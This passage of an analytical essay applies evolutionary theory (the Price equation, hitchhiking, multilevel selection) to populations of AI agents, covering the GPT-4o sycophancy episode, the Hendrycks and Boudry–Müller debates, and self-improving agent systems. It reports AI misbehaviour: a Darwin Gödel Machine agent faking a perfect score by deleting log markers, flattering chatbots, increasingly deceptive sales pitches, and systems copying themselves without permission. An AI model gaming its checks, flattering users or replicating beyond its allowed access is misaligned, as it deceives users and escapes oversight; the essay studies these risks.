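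Now suppose the company retrains every successor before release, and this halves its rate of skipping. Selection still adds 0.6 points, but the second term is now −2.97, and the mean falls to about 3.0%. Much weaker retraining would also have been enough to stop the rise, since removing about a tenth of the tendency each cycle balances selection exactly. If the company then leaves out the retraining for a few cycles, the mean starts to rise again. (The example has no penalty for skipping checks. A large enough one would reverse the sign of the covariance.)

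The equation holds whatever the reason for the numbers. If F had been assigned the easiest customers, the covariance would be the same. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) uses the equation as a common form for learning and natural selection, so a population of agents fitting it is not evidence of natural selection.

Under the equation, agents can still get worse at whatever earns them copies. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* applies it to fitness itself and finds that mean fitness must rise without mutation but may fall with it. A company that always copied its best-selling agents could still end up with agents that sell less well if retraining introduced faults quickly enough.

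### How fast a variant can spread

If a variant leaves 1 + s copies for every copy its rivals leave, the ratio of its share to theirs is multiplied by 1 + s each cycle. A variant that starts at 1% of the population has a ratio of 1 to 99, so to reach half it needs

ln 99 / ln(1 + s) cycles.

A variant with a 5% advantage per cycle takes about 94 cycles to grow from 1% of the population to half, and one with a 50% advantage takes about 11. Growing from half to 99% takes equally long.

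How many years this takes depends on how often people choose what to copy. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in its first year. At that pace, 94 cycles would take about 19 years and 11 cycles a little over two. But a company that revised its prompts every day would complete 94 cycles in about three months, so small advantages probably matter most for the parts of an agent that are easiest to change.

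These figures fit a market in which many companies each adjust what they use, but they are a poor fit for a single company's default model, which one decision can replace everywhere. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI expanded a GPT-4o update from a small trial to all its users in two days.

### Traits that accompany profitable ones

A trait can have a positive covariance with fitness without contributing to sales. Suppose F succeeds because it reads receipts well, and skips identity checks for an unrelated reason. When the company copies F for its reading, it also copies the tendency to skip checks. Biologists call this hitchhiking, because a harmful gene can spread by being close to a useful one. Engineers could break the link by training a variant that reads receipts like F and checks identities like D, but only if they know that F skips checks.

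The April update shows how this can happen. Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o, and tests of intelligence and safety narrowed them to a handful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of these, known inside the company as HH, did best in the A/B test, where users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It was extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they were right. For example, it told a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential.

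OpenAI withdrew HH within days and went back to GG, a version from March. GG was also sycophantic, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. So GG's sycophancy stayed in the default chatbot because it came with skills OpenAI wanted. Flattery seems to have helped HH more directly, because users liked it.

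OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but the company thinks that together they made the model sycophantic.

Experiments have produced different results on how much users want to be flattered. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those people tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality.

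In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people slightly disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than an ordinary commercial model. They also preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o. The paper suggests this may be because companies have already adjusted their models to the amount of sycophancy users like. If so, selection by users would hold sycophancy at that level instead of continuing to raise it, though the level that keeps people coming back may still be bad for them.

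In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether dishonesty accompanies commercial success. They had two language models write pairs of sales pitches for real products. Twenty simulated customers, played by another model, each picked a pitch from every pair, and El and Zou fine-tuned the models on the winners. In one version, they also trained the models to predict the customers' reasons. They did the same with election messages and social media posts.

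After training with reasons, a Llama model beat its untrained self in 55.9% of simulated sales comparisons. Human participants also preferred its pitches in 520 of 925 cases. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. If companies distributed copies of each variant in proportion to the comparisons it won against randomly chosen rivals, a variant with a 55.9% win rate against the others would grow from 1% of the market to half in just over 40 cycles.

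The harmful behaviours El and Zou looked for increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across two models, three tasks and two training methods, though many of the increases were small. The exceptions were the Llama model's social media posts, which became more popular while disinformation fell from 7.78% to as little as 5.53%. A Qwen model misrepresented products more after one kind of training, although its sales barely improved. So dishonesty often accompanies success, but the connection varies with the model and the market. El and Zou selected among pitches by a single model, so they did not test competition between lineages.

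*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to track traits that spread this way during the later stages of training. It distinguishes them from reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, because the reward need not target a hitchhiking trait. A company could therefore fix every loophole in its measure of success and still end up with traits it never wanted.

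### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a notice period (Willison, 2025). Conversations begun with GPT-4o now opened in GPT-5. Many users found the new model cold. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some announced they had cancelled their subscriptions. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it".

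GPT-4o lasted another six months. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this may have been about 100,000 people. The figure is an imperfect measure of popularity. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users and nobody else could choose it, so the company had partly determined the result it used to justify the retirement.

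Lewontin's first condition, variation, clearly held. The two models differed in warmth, which mattered to users. His second condition requires variants to survive and reproduce at different rates. The protest helped GPT-4o survive by keeping it running for longer, but the case does not show that the model left successors.

Heredity is the hardest of the three to establish. OpenAI wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered friendlier styles, so a trait that users had defended reappeared in later models. If engineers trained GPT-5.1 on GPT-4o's conversations, then GPT-4o was one of its parents, as in distillation. But they may have read the complaints and written new examples of friendly conversation. In that case they copied an idea that users had put into words, and the later models would have turned out the same even if GPT-4o's weights had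 already been deleted. OpenAI's announcement is compatible with both. The case is good evidence that users can affect which variants survive and what engineers aim for next, but weak evidence of evolution by natural selection among models.

Some users tried to create descendants of GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes people who set up their own versions through the API, the connection that lets outside software use a model, with the original GPT-4o as the teacher. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, describes a campaigner who asked OpenAI in October 2026 to publish the weights of retired models. If OpenAI agreed, anybody with suitable hardware could copy GPT-4o exactly, and its future would no longer depend on the company. OpenAI plans to remove the remaining versions of GPT-4o from the API on 14 January 2027, along with the versions customers have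 fine-tuned from them.

### Selection, learning and deliberate search

The engineers who made GPT-5.1 friendlier could train for friendliness directly, without waiting for a friendly variant to outsell the others. Agents can also increasingly propose and test changes to themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the speed of these processes in a mathematical model.

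Everyone in the model chooses between two actions, a and b. In a proportion p of generations a is the right choice for everyone, and in the rest b is. Individuals who chose correctly leave m offspring and the others leave none. If a fraction f of a lineage chooses a, its expected logarithmic growth per generation is

log m + p · log f + (1 − p) · log(1 − f),

which is greatest when f equals p. A companion paper, *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), gives an example in which finishing the task pays in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct pays in the other 20%. A lineage whose copies all put the task first dies out the first time conduct pays, so the fastest-growing lineage splits its copies 80 to 20. The growth that a lineage loses by choosing a different f is

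R = p · log(p/f) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − f)),

which Lo and Zhao call growth regret.

They then suppose that p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6, when one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour and everyone else has the old one. They ask how many generations pass before the population's regret falls to 1% of its initial value.

With plain selection, which Lo and Zhao call Darwinian, behaviour never changes within a lineage, and adaptation takes about 145 generations. The rare lineage needs roughly 114 of those to reach half the population, because its growth advantage is only about 0.081 per generation on the logarithmic scale. If no lineage had the right behaviour at the start, the population would never adapt.

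With inherited (Lamarckian) learning, the poorly adapted lineage also closes 10% of the gap to the best behaviour in each generation and passes on the improvement. This takes about 22 generations and works even if the right behaviour is absent at the start.

In agent-directed search, the lineage generates one or more variants of itself, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before. Adaptation takes 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten. Returns diminish because no variant can close more than half the gap. If each trial costs money, the cheapest way to adapt is to try fewer variants on harder problems, where even the best one achieves little.

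The ranking depends on the assumptions. Learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 7.8% of the gap per generation, which is not far below the 10% that Lo and Zhao assume. They also assume that every variant moves in the right direction. Real changes to software often make it worse, as nearly all the random errors did in Hintze's self-copying programs. But engineers and capable agents do much better than chance, so it's plausible that deliberate search is far faster than waiting for a rare variant to spread.

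Faster search also makes a faulty evaluator more dangerous. Lo and Zhao suppose that the evaluator, the search and the learning all use the wrong target. The agent then approaches that target at the same rate as it would have approached the right one, and its measured performance keeps improving. Its true regret never disappears, and generating more variants brings it to the wrong behaviour sooner.

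In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents rewrite their own code, and the versions that score well become parents of new ones. One descendant was supposed to stop inventing results from tools it had not used. It got a perfect score by removing the markers in its logs that the evaluator used to detect invented results. OpenAI's thumbs-up reward was a milder case of the same problem, because users' approval is an imperfect sign of a good answer.

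In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake, because the lineage with the truly best behaviour grows faster than the one that has settled on the wrong target. But if the target is nearly right, the advantage is tiny. Suppose the best value is 0.6 and the evaluator aims at 0.5. The better lineage then has an advantage of only about 2% per generation. If it starts at one in 10,000, it needs around 450 generations to reach half the population, while the search reaches the wrong target in a few generations.

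This correction works only if outcomes outside the evaluator's control determine which agents reproduce. If the customer-service company uses this month's sales both to judge its agents and to decide which to copy, selection and search push towards the same mistake. Even a correct evaluator in Lo and Zhao's model favours only the behaviour that leaves the most offspring. If customers reward quick refunds and nobody pays for the fraud that follows, that behaviour includes skipping the identity check.

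## Breeding by people or open competition

The customer-service company could keep agents that skip identity checks from spreading, because it decides which agents to copy. But if a rival wins customers with agents that pay refunds quickly without any checks, the company may feel forced to follow. Researchers disagree about how far this kind of competition takes the choice away from people, and therefore about whether today's agents evolve more like farm animals or wild ones.

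### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises hold, the most influential agents will probably be selfish, even if nobody designs them to be.

"Selfish" describes an agent's behaviour, not its motives. Selfish behaviour spreads the agent's own information, often at the expense of others. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because a lioness without young cubs is readier to mate. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would soon become rare, even though lions know nothing about genes. Under this broad definition, an agent that takes over a person's job often counts as selfish. A population of agents could therefore become more selfish without ever resisting the people who run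 it.

For the first premise, Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet Lewontin's three conditions. Agents will vary, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. They will resemble their predecessors, even when trained from scratch, because developers reuse designs and data that worked before. They will also spread at different rates, because useful agents will attract more users, though agents that only appear useful may do so too.

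These conditions lead to selfishness through competition. Hendrycks imagines that most companies instruct their agents never to break the law, while a few tell theirs not to get caught. An agent with the looser instruction has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. Supervision loosens in a similar way. A company checks its agents' work carefully at first, finds nothing to correct for months, and drops the checks to save money. A conscientious developer cannot stop this alone, because less conscientious rivals will take its customers. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented coordination between companies and countries could stop it.

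The size of the advantage depends on enforcement. Suppose breaking a rule earns an amount g, and the authorities catch the agent with probability p and fine its owner F. On average, breaking the rule pays only if

g > p · F.

If an agent earns an extra $20 by misstating the refund policy and the fine is $1,000, it makes money on average when the chance of a fine is 1% and loses money when the chance is 5%. Hendrycks's story assumes that the expected fine, p · F, will usually stay low.

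### Domesticated agents

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks's two premises use "natural selection" in different senses. Lewontin's conditions cover any selection, including selective breeding by farmers, but the tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who breeds. Dog breeding and the evolution of lions both meet Lewontin's conditions, yet dog breeding has produced many meek and obedient breeds because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

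The usual test of domestication is who controls reproduction. House cats are at best partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates, and animals that escape human control altogether "go feral". Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated by this test. People decided what to build, test and release; GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing in the wild.

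Domesticated animals can still be dangerous, because domestication gives breeders the traits they select for, and other people may not want those traits. Some breeders have deliberately produced vicious dogs, and an army that bred AI systems to attack an enemy would control their reproduction as fully as dog breeders do.

Engineers can use foresight both in making changes, whose effects they can roughly predict, and in choosing which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the choosing matters more. Dog breeding supports this view, since breeders got docile animals by selecting among mutations that nobody directed. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* predicts even more direction in future, when AI systems design their own successors. Boudry and Friederich argue that such systems would also choose deliberately, so selection would not become blind just because people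 had stopped doing it. This is little comfort, because the systems would be selecting by their own criteria.

Hendrycks's main point was about markets, and Boudry and Friederich respond to it with examples from older technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under competition, and p · F was high in both industries.

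Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has too many uses for regulators to list everything that might go wrong, whereas they can for a reactor, and that engineers understand much less about how AI works than they do about these other technologies. But Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics, although their crops occasionally surprised them, as when some potato varieties turned poisonous.

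The comparison with aviation works best for failures that people notice and can trace. Plane crashes make the news, but a customer whom an agent misled about a refund may never find out, and then p is close to zero however large the fine. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days partly because the flattery was obvious.

### Breeding for a trait that weakens control

In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels draw a similar distinction between breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which success depends on an open environment and people's control erodes. They warn that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

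One of their examples is Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a response to their paper, Boudry accepts Tierra as a real case of blind evolution. Nobody told the programs what to aim for, and parasites evolved among them, followed by parasites of the parasites. But Tierra's researchers kept it inside a sealed environment, so its competition was open only in the sense that nobody chose the winners.

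Müller and colleagues find breeding less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich do. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises the objection. Farmers have bred animals and plants for traits that do not affect how easily people control them, such as coat colour or the taste of milk. Developers will breed AI for cognitive capacity, and humans control other species largely because humans have more of it. Each successful round of breeding would therefore narrow the gap that control depends on.

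The Price equation shows what has to be true for this to happen. Let z be the trait that breeders want and c be how easily people can control the agent. Suppose fitness rises in a straight line with the wanted trait, so that w = a + b·z, where a and b are constants and b is positive. If copying is faithful, the average controllability changes each generation by

Δc̄ = b · Cov(z, c) / w̄.

In cows, the covariance between milk yield and manageability is presumably near zero, and centuries of breeding for milk have left them about as manageable as before. If cleverer agents are harder to control, the covariance between cleverness and controllability is negative, and breeding for cleverness reduces control even though no breeder wants that.

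Boudry thinks the covariance is zero for machines too. Programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and programs that beat every grandmaster are no harder to switch off than the early ones. In Boudry's view, a drive to dominate does not come with intelligence. Somebody has to program it, or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it.

Chess is a convenient example, though, because a chess program can act only on the board, so playing better gives it no new way to affect the people who run it. A programming agent that gets better at finding faults in software probably also gets better at finding faults in the software that confines it, whether or not it is inclined to use them. The covariance is therefore likely to vary from one ability to another, and it may well be negative for the abilities that developers currently prize.

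Boudry also points out that developers retrain models that behave deceptively, and that successive models have scored better on tests of alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. This is good evidence that control has not collapsed, but it does not show whether the covariance is positive or negative, because the trend in test scores is the sum of both parts of the Price equation, selection and changes during copying. Scores could rise because abilities and control go together, or because retraining more than makes up for a loss from selection. If retraining is the cause, the improvement will last only as long as developers keep retraining and the tests keep detecting what needs correcting.

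### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed these arguments into a commentary that PNAS published in July 2026. He accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but argues that Müller and colleagues overstate how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) start from the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, they argue, the only acceptable course is to act now and plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

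Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that people who apply the precautionary principle count the harm a technology might do but ignore the harm of going without it. Opposition to nuclear power, for instance, kept coal plants running, and their air pollution killed tens of thousands of people. Boudry concedes that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment. The Rio Declaration is also milder than Müller and colleagues' use of it, because it calls for cost-effective measures, which cannot be identified without counting costs. The principle guides action when the facts are uncertain, but it cannot settle how Darwinian today's agents are. The two sides are fairly close on what to do, since both would ban the release of self-replicating agents.

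Their more specific disagreement is about testing. Müller and colleagues say that even breeders who keep control of copying can go wrong, because they can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, which they call its phenotype. Rare catastrophic failures may not appear in tests. If a failure occurs independently with probability q on each task, the chance that n tests all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

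If a failure occurs once in 100,000 tasks, 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. But if the customer-service company's 9,000 agents each handle 100 customers a day, the same failure will occur about nine times daily.

Boudry correctly replies that selection by phenotype is nothing new, since dog breeders knew nothing about embryology or genes. But a breeder who overlooks a dangerous temperament gets a few dangerous dogs, which other people will probably notice before the line spreads, whereas a company can deploy thousands of agents with the same flaw in an afternoon.

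They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI systems leverage over people, which a system could use to gain the ability to replicate. Boudry thinks this argument is confused. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives birds in the biological sense, because its genes spread if the trick works. A language model that produces deceptive text is imitating the people who wrote its training data, and its future propagation doesn't depend on whether anyone believes the text.

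That last claim is right about a single running copy but too strong about a lineage. HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, probably won its user trial partly because its answers praised bad ideas, so the success of misleading answers did affect which variant spread. Boudry and Friederich say that deception would be truly Darwinian only if the trait built up over many generations without provoking an effective response from designers. OpenAI responded to HH within days, but only partly fixed the problem, because the version it restored also flattered users.

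Müller and colleagues had also asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, whereas AI has evolved entirely under human control. Müller and colleagues reply that they agree about the virus and that AI may only be at an early stage. They explain that their comparison was about regulation, because people knew before the pandemic how new diseases could arise and could have done more to prevent it. So neither side believes that today's agents are already a product of open competition.

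### Four populations of agents

"Today's agents" covers several populations, and they differ in the respects that matter here. The table scores four of them.

| Population | Heredity | Variation | Who controls copying | Who sets the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's successive closed models | Medium: weights, data and methods carry over in unknown proportions | Low: a handful of candidates per release | The company | The company, which partly follows its users |
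| Open-weight models on Hugging Face | High for most fine-tuned copies | High: over a million models | Anyone who has downloaded the weights | Everyone who picks a model to build on |
| The Darwin Gödel Machine | High: each new agent starts from its parent's code | Medium: agents rewrite their code | A fixed procedure that researchers wrote | Researchers, through programming tests |
| Agents that copy themselves without permission | Very high: exact copies of the weights | Close to none so far | The agent, until somebody stops it | Nobody |

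A company that keeps its model weights private is the clearest example of a breeder. It makes few variants, its engineers design most of the differences between them, and it can withdraw a model everywhere with one decision. Its control is weaker if it chooses between candidates by how many users return, because users then make part of the choice without intending to breed anything.

Open-weight models are those whose weights anybody can download. Most are on Hugging Face, which also records which model each one came from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these records to build family trees for 1.86 million models. Some models have far more descendants than others, although fame and timing could explain much of the difference.

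Laufer and colleagues also found that descendants differ from their ancestors in consistent directions. Models that could handle many languages tend to have English-only descendants. Licences become less restrictive, even though one might expect people who build on a commercially licensed model to keep its terms. Model cards, the pages that describe a model and its training, become shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

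These trends reflect consistent differences between parent and child models, which the Price equation separates from the effect of selection. Suppose multilingual and English-only models leave equally many descendants, but a tenth of the people who fine-tune a multilingual model train it only on English. The share of English-only models will then grow steadily without any selection for them. Evidence of selection would have to show that English-only models leave more descendants than similar multilingual ones.

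These trends can weaken people's control over later models. If a licence changes between parent and child, the original developer's conditions may not bind later generations. People choosing a model to build on know less about it if model cards get shorter, and they can't select against faults they don't know about.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of programming agents and repeatedly selects parents from it. Each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent, which the system tests and then either adds to the archive or discards. The name refers to the Gödel machine, an older idea for a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are seldom feasible, so the newer system tests each change instead. Because the archive preserves several lines of agents, the search can return to an old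 variant when a promising one stops producing better agents.

Müller and colleagues think this method is moving slowly towards an ecosystem, because the agents also improve their ability to improve themselves. Boudry replies that people chose the two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot, that largely determine which agents reproduce. *Darwin Gödel Machine* supports Boudry's point, since the agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. But people's control over copying did not guarantee the result they intended, because one descendant got its perfect score by tampering with its logs.

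Later systems hand over more of the process. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, which is closer to a biologist's idea of fitness than the agent's own score. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two others, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, make the procedure for modifying agents editable as well. An agent that could also rewrite the tests, or the rule for choosing parents, would no longer be under a breeder's control in any useful sense, even if people could unplug the computer it ran on.

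The remaining population exists mainly in experiments. Müller and colleagues cite work in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and other work in which they exploited weaknesses in a computer to make unauthorised copies. They add that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". The copies had the same weights as the original, and as Hintze argued, perfect copies leave no differences for selection to act on. Differences could arise if such agents carried their notes with them or fine-tuned their copies.

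So the population that people control least also varies least. Models on Hugging Face vary widely, but a person usually decides to make each new one. An ecosystem scenario needs both abundant variation and uncontrolled copying, and none of the four populations yet has both.

### Many breeders or an ecology

Hugging Face is the hardest of the four to classify. Müller and colleagues argue that Boudry and Friederich have one central breeder in mind, but that anyone can copy and alter open weights at little cost. Users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which variants spread, and this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A developer may select a model for docility, but social media platforms may then select its descendants for holding people's attention, and criminals may select them for getting past filters.

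Boudry answers that breeding is usually dispersed. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and most dog breeds through separate decisions, without a central programme and often without thinking of themselves as breeders. On this view, if some people select for addictive chatbots, the harm comes from human intentions, much as it does with cigarettes. Boudry adds that AI should be less likely to converge on one selfish type if many people with different tastes do the selecting, because they will pull its lineages in different directions.

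Many of those decisions are examples of what Darwin called unconscious selection, which Boudry and Friederich mention only in passing. Darwin placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection, and used it for cases where people favour certain animals or plants without meaning to change the breed. Somebody who downloads the cheapest model that works is selecting in this way, since nobody need have intended the long-term result of such choices.

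Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced such a result in an experiment described in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They set up populations of 20 agents that did arithmetic with five-digit numbers, such as multiplying two pairs and subtracting one product from the other. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer, right or wrong. When one went bankrupt, the experimenters picked a parent at random from the five most profitable agents and asked the model to rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation" for a new agent. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew how payment worked.

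In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote. An agent that wrote the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Each market ran ten times for 25 rounds. The experimenters also ran a neutral version with no money, in which they replaced two agents at random each round.

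| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, although nobody had penalised it. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and were right more often, with a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, so selecting for brevity also selected for wrong answers. Müller and colleagues fear this kind of negative covariance between control and the trait that gets agents copied. Here that trait was brevity, and accuracy stood in for control. The surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator", while those in the other market included instructions to work step by step and check calculations. In eight of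 the ten runs with token charges, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

The neutral runs help separate the effects of selection from those of rewriting. Accuracy rose in these runs too, perhaps because the model tended to make prompts more elaborate, although the rise could be chance. Selection for brevity was strong enough to overcome any such tendency.

Both sides can use these results. Two markets with different rules produced opposite kinds of agent from the same starting point, which fits Boudry's expectation that varied selectors will produce varied breeds. But Pilgrim and colleagues point out that most real systems charge for tokens or limit them. If a hospital, a games company and a law firm choose models for different reasons but all pay by the token, their agents will diverge in many respects while facing the same pressure to be brief. Convergence between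 lineages therefore depends less on the number of selectors than on what the selectors have in common.

The experiment does not include customers who notice wrong answers and leave. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that agents this poor would be unlikely to succeed where somebody checks the work. Their result applies best to tasks that are impossible or too expensive to check. For those tasks, a market of human buyers can breed agents that none of the buyers wants.

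Distinguishing dispersed breeding from an ecology requires observing how selectors respond to information. Researchers could choose a trait that most people who build on open models say they do not want, such as misreporting whether a task succeeded. They could measure it in many models, check whether models with more of it leave more descendants than others of similar age, size, price and ability, and then publish the measurements. Under dispersed breeding, people will respond by turning to other models, and any advantage will shrink or reverse. If the trait keeps spreading among models built by people who object to it, their preferences are not controlling selection, and the population is behaving like an ecology with respect to that trait. The family trees of Laufer and colleagues could supply the counts of descendants, but somebody would still have to measure the behaviour.

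Comparing lineages that serve different purposes can also help identify the source of an unwanted trait. If companions, programming agents and customer-service agents all start to misreport more, the cause is probably a pressure common to their markets, whereas a change in only one group is more likely to come from that group's particular selectors.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody makes it measurable. They list five things to look for: agents that create new instances of themselves; prompts, memories or code that persist from one version to the next; ways of altering them; pressures that favour some versions; and access to outside resources such as web browsers or cloud servers. The list is a good way to find systems that could evolve, but it doesn't show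 who controls them. It would flag much of the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose copying people control, along with agents loose on the internet.

On present evidence, Boudry's description of Hugging Face seems right for traits that people can see and compare, such as the languages a model handles or its score on a programming test. Müller and colleagues are nearer the truth for traits that are hard to observe and accompany low cost or high scores, because breeders cannot select against a trait they cannot see. Both descriptions can apply to the same model, and breeders can start selecting on a hidden trait once somebody finds an easy way to measure it.

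## Copy, lineage, team or firm: the level at which selection acts

Anyone who wants to select against a hidden trait has to decide at which level to test for it. The customer-service company could test how often each of its agents misleads customers, but agents increasingly work in teams, and a team can mislead a customer even if every member would pass the test alone. For example, one agent might leave out a condition when it summarises a refund offer, and another might pass on the summary unchanged. If the company keeps or scraps whole teams, it will learn little about the traits it is selecting for by testing agents one at a time.

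### Selection at several levels at once

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) compares life to a set of Russian dolls. A beehive contains bees, the bees contain cells, and the cells contain chromosomes made of genes. Things at each level vary, multiply and pass on their differences, so selection can act on all the levels at once and may favour different traits at each. A cell that ignores the signals to stop dividing leaves more descendants than its neighbours, but the resulting tumour may kill the animal and those descendants with it.

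Suppose the company runs two teams of ten agents. Some agents are helpers, which write up difficult cases for their teammates. The notes make everyone on the team more productive, but writing them takes time that a helper could have spent on its own cases. The company copies agents in proportion to the number of cases they close.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers at the start | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 50% |
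| Copies left per helper | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.48 |
| Copies left per other agent | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| Helpers in the next cycle | 78% | 17% | 53% |

Helpers lose ground in both teams, yet their share of the whole population rises, because the team with many helpers grows faster. The covariance in the Price equation splits into two parts that show this:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov_team(w, z)],

where w is an agent's fitness, z is 1 for a helper and 0 for any other agent, and W and Z are the averages for each team. The part between teams is +0.072 and the part within teams is −0.032. Their sum, divided by the mean fitness of 1.4, gives a rise of 2.9 percentage points.

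The rise would not last if the teams stayed separate, because Team 1 would come to dominate and the share of helpers inside it would keep falling. To sustain the rise, the company would have to keep forming new teams in which helpers again end up mostly with other helpers, or judge whole teams and copy all the members of a team equally often. With equal copying, the within-team part of selection would be zero, so selection would not act against helping.

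### Counting members and counting daughter groups

"Group selection" has two meanings, which the philosopher Samir Okasha set out in a 2006 book. In multilevel selection 1, a group's fitness is the number of new members it produces. Team 1 was fitter in this sense, although nobody founded a new team. In multilevel selection 2, a group's fitness is the number of daughter groups it leaves, so a beehive that doubles in size has not reproduced until it sends out a swarm. Some philosophers object that these are two descriptions of one process, since daughter groups consist of their members' descendants. The distinction is still useful for AI agents because it separates a company that copies the members of good teams from one that copies whole teams.

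| Level | Does belonging to it help the members spread? | Does it leave daughters of its own kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Single copy | Yes: a useless note in its memory spreads if the copy sells well and the company reuses its memory | Seldom: most running copies shut down without descendants |
| Lineage | Yes: a famous ancestor attracts people to the whole family | Yes, when a branch becomes the base of a new family |
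| Team | Yes, if the company copies the members of successful teams | Only if somebody builds new teams on the model of old ones |
| Firm with its models | Yes: a firm with many customers can run many copies of a mediocre model | Seldom |

*EVOCHAMBER* (2026) describes software that picks a team of three agents from a pool for each task. It then updates each agent's competence score based on the result, so an agent's teammates affect how often the software picks it later. But the software forms a new team for every task, so no team can have offspring.

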